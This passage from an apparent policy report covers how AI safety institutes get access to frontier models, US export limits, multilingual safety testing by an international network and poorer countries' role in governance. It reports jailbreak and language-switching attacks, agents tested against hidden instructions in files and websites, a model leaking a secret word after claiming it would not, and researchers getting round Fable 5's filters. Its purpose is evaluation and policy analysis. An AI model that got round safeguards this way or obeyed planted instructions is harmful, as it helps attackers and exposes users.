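|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the product treats an ordinary user | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Use with safeguards removed | How skilled the model is at dangerous tasks | How well the safeguards work, unless the tester also tries the normal version |
| Pre-release access | What the risks are while the developer can still reduce them | Changes that the developer makes after the test |
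| Access to internal workings | Some of the reasons for the model's behaviour | Anything that current methods cannot interpret |

A tester may have one of these without the others. Pre-release access, for example, can come with the safeguards on or off.

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from testers who have only the public version. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave the public Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and lifted some of them in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an older model answers when Fable 5's filters block a request. A tester who used Fable 5 to look for flaws in a power company's software could therefore end up scoring the older model.

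The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without such safeguards, on a simulated company network that took five months to build. Both models broke in, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute also saw them do original security research, which it had not seen models do before. A tester with only the public versions would probably have received refusals and learned much less.

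Testing before release gives a developer time to fix problems. The British and American governments tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By May 2026 the American center had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the developers supply versions with weaker safeguards and allow tests in classified settings.

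A model's internal workings include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activity as it answers. Access to them might help testers work out whether the model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. Few outsiders have this access. The Indian Express reported in the spring that even the British institute receives no information about how the leading models are trained.

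Developers have sensible reasons to limit access. The first is security, since a model that can find flaws in software is dangerous if attackers can use it. Testers usually use a model remotely and never hold a copy, but someone could still steal their login. Developers' own security is imperfect too. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, by then the British institute's former chief scientist, said AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

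Trade secrets also make developers wary of giving access. An unreleased model shows what a company is about to sell, and details of its training could help a competitor. A developer may be especially wary of an institute whose parent ministry also funds AI companies, as India's does.

Requests for access also take up developers' staff time. Anthropic has promised to have its technical staff work alongside American government evaluators. If a developer lent two engineers for three weeks to each of 40 institutes, each new model would require 240 weeks of work, or about five years for one engineer. A regional institute that made one request for ten countries would be much easier to accommodate.

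### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

Other European bodies had to wait for access. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which now helps to run the country's institute, learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had asked for access for weeks without success. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission's AI Office its own cybersecurity model.

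In late May Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides also negotiated how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. American restrictions then complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) notes that it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then it also had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

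India is the clearest case of access outside the rich countries. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to about 40 companies, mostly American, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. None appeared to be Indian. Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) describes how India's government raised the matter with Anthropic and the US government. In June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations, including some from India. Sources quoted by Metro Vaartha said that there were fewer than ten Indian organisations and that they included government agencies.

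These Indian bodies received Mythos to protect their own systems, not to evaluate the model for the public. India's AI safety institute was still advertising for a director at the time. No institute in a poorer country is known to have tested Mythos.

Smaller countries would find India's route hard to follow. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* names 14 countries besides the United States, and India is the only one in the Global South. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Sierra Leone has fewer than 10 million people, so an attack on its power company would affect far fewer. But Anthropic planned to give priority to safety-testing organisations worldwide in later rounds, according to Outlook Business' *What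 is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*. A new institute might qualify then, if the American government allowed it.

### American restrictions in 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government banned Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

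The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, an interested party, replied that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also improved the filter, and American government testers judged the resulting safeguards extremely strong. On 26 June the commerce secretary cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add foreign ones.

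Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In September it asked for new models to be withheld from the British institute. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The reasoning makes some sense for a model that can break into computers, because a foreign tester would otherwise have it before American companies had repaired their software.

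The government reversed its request in October. Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. The minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute was also testing Mythos 5.1.

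A new institute therefore needs the goodwill of both the developer and the American government. Britain went at least a month without access to Mythos 5.1, despite its close alliance with the United States, its institute's strong reputation and a minister who could lobby Washington. A country without these advantages, such as Sierra Leone, might wait far longer.

Access may soon depend on more formal rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and want the United States to set the terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models to make them comply. Published criteria would be better than private negotiation, but they could also oblige a country to accept American conditions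 that have little to do with safety.

### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

The European Commission gained another way to get access on 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also fine the developer, require it to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

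This gives the Commission something the British institute lacks, but mainly for models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so the law probably did not cover it. The Commission might have a better case for access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model in Europe as Fable 5. Nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

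ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the new powers began. The powers may have helped, but Anthropic had already made its offer in May, and the EU had been lobbying for months by then.

Voluntary agreements work better than legal powers for unreleased models, because the company and the institute can start before there is anything on sale to regulate. But the company can end the agreement or give the institute less than it needs. A government that can have both should use a voluntary agreement before release and its legal powers afterwards. Neither would overcome an American export ban. A developer facing conflicting American and European demands might have to stop selling the model in Europe.

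Sierra Leone could pass a similar law, but it would struggle to enforce it. Suppose a developer made a profit of $500,000 a year there before testing, released two new models a year, and had to spend $300,000 on staff and lawyers for each compulsory test. It would lose $100,000 a year by staying. If it left, people in Sierra Leone would lose the product and the institute would have nothing to test. A fine would also be hard to collect from a company with no office in the country.

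The sums change if neighbours act together. If the same developer earned $20 million a year across West Africa and had to pay for only one set of tests, the $600,000 would be a tolerable cost. The region's economic community, ECOWAS, tried something similar in 2010, when its members agreed on a common data protection act that required each to pass a national law, but several still had none more than a decade later. A common AI law would need a shared enforcement body to avoid the same problem. It would also need the participation of Nigeria, which has well over half of the community's population.

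A small country could make a demand that is easier to meet, which is to see the evaluation a developer has already given to a stronger authority. Many medicines regulators work this way. Through a World Health Organization procedure, they receive full assessment reports in confidence, with the manufacturer's consent, so they don't have to repeat the whole review. Sierra Leone, for example, could require AI developers to share such a report before selling to its government. A developer would have little reason to give up the sale over a document that already existed, unless the report contained findings that it wanted to hide or that another government had classified.

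### Alternatives to pre-release access

A new institute can start by testing released models, which most local services use. It should get the developer's written permission before trying to defeat any safeguards, because the developer may otherwise suspend the institute's account. It can report what it finds through public channels, such as the programme that Anthropic opened in 2026 for outside researchers who discover weaknesses in Fable 5. If it tests only released models, however, it would miss the chance to have a problem fixed before launch.

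Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give institutes more access. No company or government can withdraw a copy that an institute already has, and its staff can study the model's internal workings and turn off some safeguards. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

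If the same gap applied to Mythos 5, an open model with similar skills would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. ENISA's hard-won access in September would then have put it only one to four months ahead of anyone with enough computers to run the open model. But if task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, then with a lag of four to seven months the newest closed models could handle tasks about two to four times as long as the best open models could. An institute that tested only open models would miss those abilities, as well as the filters and tools that companies add to their own products.

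Visiting staff could see more recent models. A tester seconded from Freetown to the British institute, for example, might help evaluate one before release. But the most sensitive work may require security clearance, which in Britain usually depends on several years of residence. An order like the one in June would also exclude the visitor because of nationality, even at an American institute. The secondment would make the visitor a better tester, but confidentiality rules would probably stop them from telling Sierra Leone's government about a specific danger.

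Supervised remote testing would let the local team ask its own questions without leaving home. It could work like this:

1. The team in Freetown writes 200 messages in Krio about emergencies in pregnancy and sends half of them to the British institute.
2. With the developer's permission, the British institute puts those messages to the unreleased model as part of its own evaluation.
3. A nurse in Freetown marks the answers, and the British institute passes any dangerous ones to the developer.
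4. After the release, the team tries the other half on the public version.

If the model did much better on the first half than on the second, the developer might have corrected only the answers it had seen. This arrangement would add little work for the developer and would not give Freetown a login that someone could steal. But the local team could not follow up a strange answer straight away, and would have to trust that the British institute had used the right settings. It also could not explore the model freely, which is how testers often find dangers that nobody thought to list.

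Full reports from an established institute would be the easiest option for a country with very few staff. They can arrive quickly, as the British findings on Mythos did, and Freetown's power company could learn from a confidential version which kinds of attack to prepare for. But the British institute currently shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A country that relied on reports would also lack the raw answers needed to check a surprising conclusion, and would miss any danger the original testers had not looked for.

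## Whether safety tests done in one country hold in another

A foreign institute's report helps a health ministry only if the results apply where people use the model. Suppose testers in London send a model 3,000 English messages about emergencies in pregnancy and get no dangerous answers. They have learned how that version of the model, with those settings, answers similar messages in English. A clinic in Kenya also needs to know whether the model understands how women describe the same emergencies in Swahili, and whether its safeguards work as well in that language. Even a perfectly translated answer could be bad advice if it sends a woman to a service that her district doesn't have. Farm advice in Hindi or Malay raises similar problems, since one country may allow a pesticide that another bans.

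### The Network's three joint exercises

The institutes' Network has studied parts of this question in three joint testing exercises. The first was a small trial. The second compared safeguards in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of its language tests. The third tested AI agents. The Network published first results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

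| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, two for each part |
| Languages | Fourteen in one of the three tests | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks; separate hacking tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of private information; 119 hacking tasks |
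| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Others taking part | Other members gave advice | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; United States in the hacking part | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Scoring of the language tests | Standard benchmark scores | An AI judge and native speakers | Two AI judges and native speakers |

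In the first exercise, the three leading institutes gave Llama the same mathematics problems in English but got different scores. Singapore initially got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared their code and logs, and found differences in how long an answer they allowed and how their software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

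Only the American team ran the test in fourteen languages. Llama scored highest in English and much lower in Swahili and Yoruba. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The test also measured knowledge rather than safety.

In the second exercise, which did measure safety, native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result, but the gaps were much larger for particular risks. On prompts meant to get around the safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, the best-scoring language was 8 points above English for one model and 14 points above it for the other.

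Kenya's team marked and analysed the Swahili answers. It found that some mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Some gave part of an illegal method before warning that it was illegal. One model revealed a secret word after responding that it would not.

Translation also changed some tests. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds harmless. Canada's team marked Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a question about pirating the poem no longer tested anything. These results come from a single run in each language, and often from very few annotators, with only one for Telugu.

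Agents did much worse than chatbots in the third exercise, although the models and tasks were different. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful job, ignore harmful instructions hidden in a file or website, or complete a harmless job safely. The stronger model passed 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the weaker one passed 23%. The combined rate for both models was about 40% in English, 37% in Hindi and 35% in Swahili. These gaps are weak evidence that pass rates differ by language, because with only 156 tasks per model, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points.

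Canada's Farsi results suggest that a model can score well on safety because it lacks skill. When the user's own request was harmless, both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the agents often failing to operate the Farsi tools they needed to do harm. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at using the language.

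Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for this exercise, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for the agents to use. It also translated and marked the Swahili tests and helped analyse the hacking results. Singapore then adapted the Kenyan tasks for Hindi by replacing the mobile money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, so one country's local test can be useful in another with some editing.

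*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises and found no later exercise. The Network has therefore not published a repeat of its language tests on newer models.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Other researchers' tests of newer models have had mixed results. The most encouraging are for leading models in widely used languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and secret information. The models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, although the researchers had expected Korean prompts to get past the safeguards more often. When the researchers removed the jailbreak tricks and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean,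 but open models became less safe in Korean than in English.

Some models are now safer in languages with little digital text than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language overall, although GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The other models' failure to understand harmful requests explained only 2.2% of cases, and after correcting for it, jailbreaks still worked 6 to 9 percentage points more often in English than in the less-resourced languages. According to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), translation alone no longer reliably gets harmful requests past safeguards, but poor machine translation can make a model look safer in isiXhosa and isiZulu than it is.

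The results are worse for many African languages:

- *LSR* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less consistently in Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo than in English.
- *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found a gap between English and Somali in all seven of its safety categories. A native speaker labelled the answers, which came from open models.
- *AfriGuard* (2026) found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the African languages it covered. Swahili and Amharic did better in some cases, and refusals rose when the researchers translated the prompts into English.
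- *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most refused less often than in English, and much of their apparent safety came from not understanding the request.

A model may detect that a request in a low-resource language (one with little training data) is harmful and still fail to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity still indicated when a request was harmful, even in languages where the models often answered it. If this is generally true, developers might be able to improve refusals without first teaching a model much more of the language.

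Accuracy is a separate problem, and for a clinic it may be the bigger one. A chatbot could refuse every harmful request in an African or South American language and still misread a description of heavy bleeding. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a chain of languages and back. With widely used languages, 97% of the best model's translations reached the quality threshold. With African and South American languages, 59% did, and the next-best model's rate was 32%.

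The gap in safeguards has narrowed or even reversed for some leading models, but a buyer cannot assume this is true of a particular product. None of these studies tested Krio, which has far fewer speakers than Yoruba or Hausa. A low-cost health service may also run on a small open model, and such models still do badly in Somali.

### When an AI model marks the answers

Testing in many languages usually relies on an AI model to mark most of the answers. In the second joint exercise, the AI judge disagreed with native speakers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. Agents were harder to judge in the third exercise, where the two AI judges disagreed with Kenya's annotators on about 40% of the Swahili tasks. Telugu, Hindi and Swahili had the highest rates of disagreement in that exercise.

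A high agreement rate can also hide missed failures. Japan compared the AI judge's marks with human ones on 400 Japanese answers from one model. The judge and the humans agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 360 cases (90%). But the humans found 81 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. The agreement rate was still high because most of the answers were acceptable.

Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a measure called Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), so 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. In the Japanese example, *e* is about 0.74 and kappa is about 0.62.

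*IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between its AI judge and bilingual reviewers. That is close to the Japanese figure, so the judge may still miss many dangerous answers. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports better results when its judge only had to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, with a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. A judge that works in Hindi may still fail in Krio, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking the choice of judge separately in each language. Little published work covers small languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on AI judges, and low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight of them.

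A nurse who checks the judge's work should therefore look at answers it marked safe as well as those it flagged. In the Japanese example, 40 of the 359 answers the judge marked safe were unacceptable. A random sample of 50 answers marked safe would contain five or six unacceptable ones on average, and at two minutes per answer the nurse could check all 50 in less than two hours.

### Which results carry over

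Tests of dangerous skills carry over best to other countries, because an attacker can choose the language. A criminal who wants to attack Freetown's power company can instruct the model in English, so an English test of its hacking skill is still relevant there. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran hacking tests in Korean and Japanese in its second exercise, but *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), its paper, gives no success rates by language. The argument that these results carry over therefore depends more on the attacker's choice of language than on measured scores.

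A good result for safeguards in one language is less reassuring because an attacker can switch to another. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in Yoruba, an attacker in London can use Yoruba and a translation program. Britain therefore has a selfish reason to want good tests in African languages. A patient who speaks only one language can't switch, and needs the model to work in that language.

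| Subject of the test | What another country can reuse | What needs local work |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking or biology | Most of the result | Checking which local systems are exposed |
| Safeguards against misuse | Any weakness found, in any language | Trying local languages and slang |
| Fraud by agents | Simulated tools and task designs | Local payment services and common scams |
| Health and farm advice | Software and general danger signs | Phrases, clinics, crops and permitted chemicals |
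| Bias, privacy and copyright | Ways of marking answers | Local groups, customs and law |

Most filters that block unsafe messages were built with English in mind. *SEA-Guard* (2026) found that even the best ones lacked the cultural knowledge needed for Southeast Asian languages, which include Malay.

Lee and colleagues have a useful way to find out why a result does not carry over from one country to another. They wrote many of their tasks in four versions, combining English or Korean with American or Korean details. When they changed the details, they kept the purpose of the request the same, for example by replacing an American military site with a comparable Korean one. This let them measure the effects of language and setting separately.

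A health ministry could use 1,000 messages about pregnancy to test whether language or local details cause more of a chatbot's errors. Suppose the chatbot gave 2 dangerous answers in English with British details, 3 in English with Sierra Leonean details, 15 in Krio with British details and 18 in Krio with Sierra Leonean details. Language would be most of the problem, so the developer should improve the chatbot's Krio before rewriting its medical advice. If the Sierra Leonean details had caused most of the errors, better Krio would not help much.

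### Testing by universities and contractors

Very little of this local work requires an AI safety institute. In the second joint exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Lee and colleagues include staff from South Korea's institute and Scale AI, an American company. Singapore AISI describes a red-teaming challenge that Singapore's media regulator ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for bias. They broke the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

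African researchers have done similar work on small budgets. Adan and colleagues describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda that needed about 20 hours of processor time, which a grant paid for. Researchers at two universities in Johannesburg had no outside funding and used their own hardware and some rented computing. They depended on volunteers to label the text. But all twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined ran on temporary resources, and none had documented access to a model before its release.

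A shared method would make such studies easier to compare. LSR is built on Inspect, so another team could add a language without starting from scratch. The mistakes in the joint exercises suggest that every team should use the same settings, run each test several times and have local experts rewrite the questions instead of only translating them. At least two native speakers should mark the answers before seeing the AI judge's verdict. Annotators could see it in the second exercise, and Japan's team recommended hiding it.

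Buying tests could also be cheaper than opening an institute. On the earlier estimates, evaluating one local service costs $45,000 in technical staff time at the smallest institute's rates, plus $4,000 to use the models. Sierra Leone could buy four evaluations a year from a university for about $200,000, excluding overheads and the nurses' time. The smallest institute would cost five times as much and do twice as many evaluations, but it would also test agents and maintain its own software.

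A contractor that also works for AI developers may not want to embarrass a customer, and a university team may break up when its grant ends. The ministry should therefore own the test questions and the raw answers, so that another team can repeat the work. It also needs at least one official who can choose what to test, judge the quality of a report and make the supplier fix the product. For a country that buys only a few AI services, that official and a long contract with a university may be enough.

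## Whether membership gives poorer countries real influence

A country that buys its tests from a university can check its own clinics' chatbots, but to have a say in the methods and standards that other governments agree on, it needs a place in the bodies that write them. Kenya has been a member of the institutes' Network since 2024, so its experience is the best available evidence of how much influence membership gives a poorer country.

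### Being present, being heard and shaping the outcome

Suppose an official from Sierra Leone attends an international meeting on testing health chatbots and proposes that every test include at least one language with little digital text. A written reply from the organisers would show that they had at least heard the proposal. If the first draft of the testing rules lacked this requirement and the final version includes it, Sierra Leone probably shaped the outcome, although another country may have wanted the same thing.

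| Level | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Attendance and membership lists | An invitation |
| Heard | A written reply to a proposal; a section that the country's experts drafted | Time to make a speech |
| Shaping the outcome | A draft that changed after the country's proposal; a test of its own that others go on to use | Its name on the final text |

A reasonable definition of fair participation is that a government whose people face a risk can put that risk on the agenda, comment before others have settled the text, and get a reason if they reject its requests. Participation can meet this definition even if poor countries don't win every argument.

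### Fairness and effectiveness

One reason to include more countries is that their people bear the consequences of AI. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, such as help with building a weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and where. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers, or a welfare system may give people no way to appeal. Orembo, who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that safety proposals often assume working courts, strong data regulators and reliable electricity because so few people from countries without them take part. A company's transparency report, for instance, does little good where no court or newspaper can act on it.

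Delegates made similar complaints at the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks.

The fairness argument would hold even if wider membership did not improve the rules. But it does not follow that every affected country needs a seat in the Network, because members could instead consult outsiders properly.

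The other reason is effectiveness, because countries that had no part in writing the rules may ignore them. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, list several ways this could matter. A country in the Global South might host the computers that train a dangerous model, or its developers might modify an open model in ways that make it dangerous. Its government might also put fast AI growth ahead of safety, then support weak international rules and relax its own data and labour laws. Abungu and colleagues expect that if such countries have to fight for a voice, they will be suspicious and give only weak support to whatever the others agree.

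Developing countries have changed international rules before. A trade agreement from the 1990s required all members of the World Trade Organization to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. In June 2001, as HIV spread, African governments and allies such as India and Brazil asked for talks on access to medicines. That November, the organization's members confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision helped countries without their own drug factories. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India and its allies won a text under which rich countries should lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, while developing countries face softer demands.

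These cases are good evidence that poorer countries can shape an outcome, but those countries acted in large coalitions, in forums that needed their agreement. One member among ten has much less bargaining power. The climate case also complicates the argument that inclusion makes rules more effective, because the compromise won wide support partly by requiring less of countries whose emissions were growing. AI rules with similar allowances might leave open the gaps that inclusion was supposed to close.

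The effectiveness argument is also stronger for some countries than for others. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 index of AI capacity that ranked Singapore third and Kenya last of 62 countries. India and Singapore could plausibly produce a dangerous model, and safety rules would be less effective if they stayed out. Sierra Leone is unlikely to produce one soon, so the case for including it depends mostly on fairness.

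### Slower decisions and Fort's three models

Wider membership can slow decisions. Each extra government may need a translation, wait for instructions from its capital or object to a sentence. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) weighs speed against legitimacy and expertise in three models for how institutes could help write standards.

| Who writes the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
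|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments that signed the Seoul statement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through existing standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

In the first model, the institutes would write standards and revise them regularly. Kenya would be excluded because it did not sign the Seoul statement. In the second, the American institute and a Chinese counterpart would negotiate standards, possibly with other countries as mediators. Fort expects these standards to spread because the two countries lead AI development, but most of the Global South would again have no part in writing them.

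The third model would use the joint AI committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and institutes would advise their national delegations. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members. A country can join without an institute, and delegations have equal votes. But the organisations typically revise standards only every five years and sell most of them. Many delegations also lack deep AI expertise, so domestic companies may end up writing the delegations' positions.

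Fort's ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The models can also be combined. The Seoul group could quickly draft a standard and submit it to the ISO/IEC committee for wider approval, but the founders would already have made the hard choices, and other countries might be able to change only the wording. Including two or three countries from outside the group in the drafting would take much less time than asking 65 delegations to write a standard from scratch.

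Delays to a text come mostly from the number of governments that must approve it. The UN's Scientific Panel showed that a wide mix of writers doesn't have to slow it down.

### How many countries take part

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and talks on a Council of Europe treaty. The report found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the seven. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all of them.

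More countries have taken part in international AI meetings since 2024, though the figures below measure only their presence. In 2024, 75 states belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives and 118 belonged to none. In July 2026, 163 delegations went to Geneva. If all of them came from UN members, at least 88 of the 118 uninvolved states sent someone. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 of the 118 were among the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration.

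African representation on expert bodies has grown too, though unevenly:

| Body | African members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body (2023) | 6 of 39 people | 15% |
| Institutes' Network (2024) | 1 of 10 members | 10% |
| Panel of the International AI Safety Report (2025 edition) | 3 of 30 countries | 10% |
| UN Scientific Panel (2026) | 8 of 40 people | 20% |

Africa has 28% of the UN's member states and nearly a fifth of the world's people. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries on the safety report's panel. Each member government's nominee could comment on drafts, but the writers and their chair decided what to change.

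Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, find a "glaring absence" of leadership from poorer countries in the main international efforts. They want these countries to help start agreements instead of signing ones that others have drafted. African governments did this in April 2025, when 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda. The declaration shows that these governments can organise themselves, but it does not bind the companies whose models they use.

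### How Kenya joined the Network

Kenya got into the Network through diplomacy, in steps that Opoku traces in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed Philip Thigo, a Kenyan technology expert, to the advisory body. In March 2024 President William Ruto made Thigo the country's technology envoy, the first in Africa, with an office that links domestic policy to foreign affairs. Kenya also co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI that month. In November Thigo represented Kenya at the Network's first meeting, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports.

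Kenya had no institute then, and it still has no working one. A draft national AI policy proposed one in July 2026. According to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback*, the Kenya AI Safety Institute would be an independent technical centre that tests and red-teams models, builds benchmarks and tracks incidents. The Star (2026) adds that it would check high-risk systems for bias and security before their wide use. The draft also proposes shared computing power for researchers and a programme to build data in Kiswahili (Swahili) and other Kenyan languages, both of which would help testers.

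The plan has moved slowly since then:

- The committee that drafted the policy aimed to finish it by June 2026, but the ministry opened the draft for public comment only on 21 July. The consultation lasted two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*.
- In September an official said that the draft was still in validation and that public participation would come later, as The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* reports. This is hard to reconcile with the July consultation, unless the government plans a second round.
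- In December a Senate committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with a separate AI bill and that legislation wait for the policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

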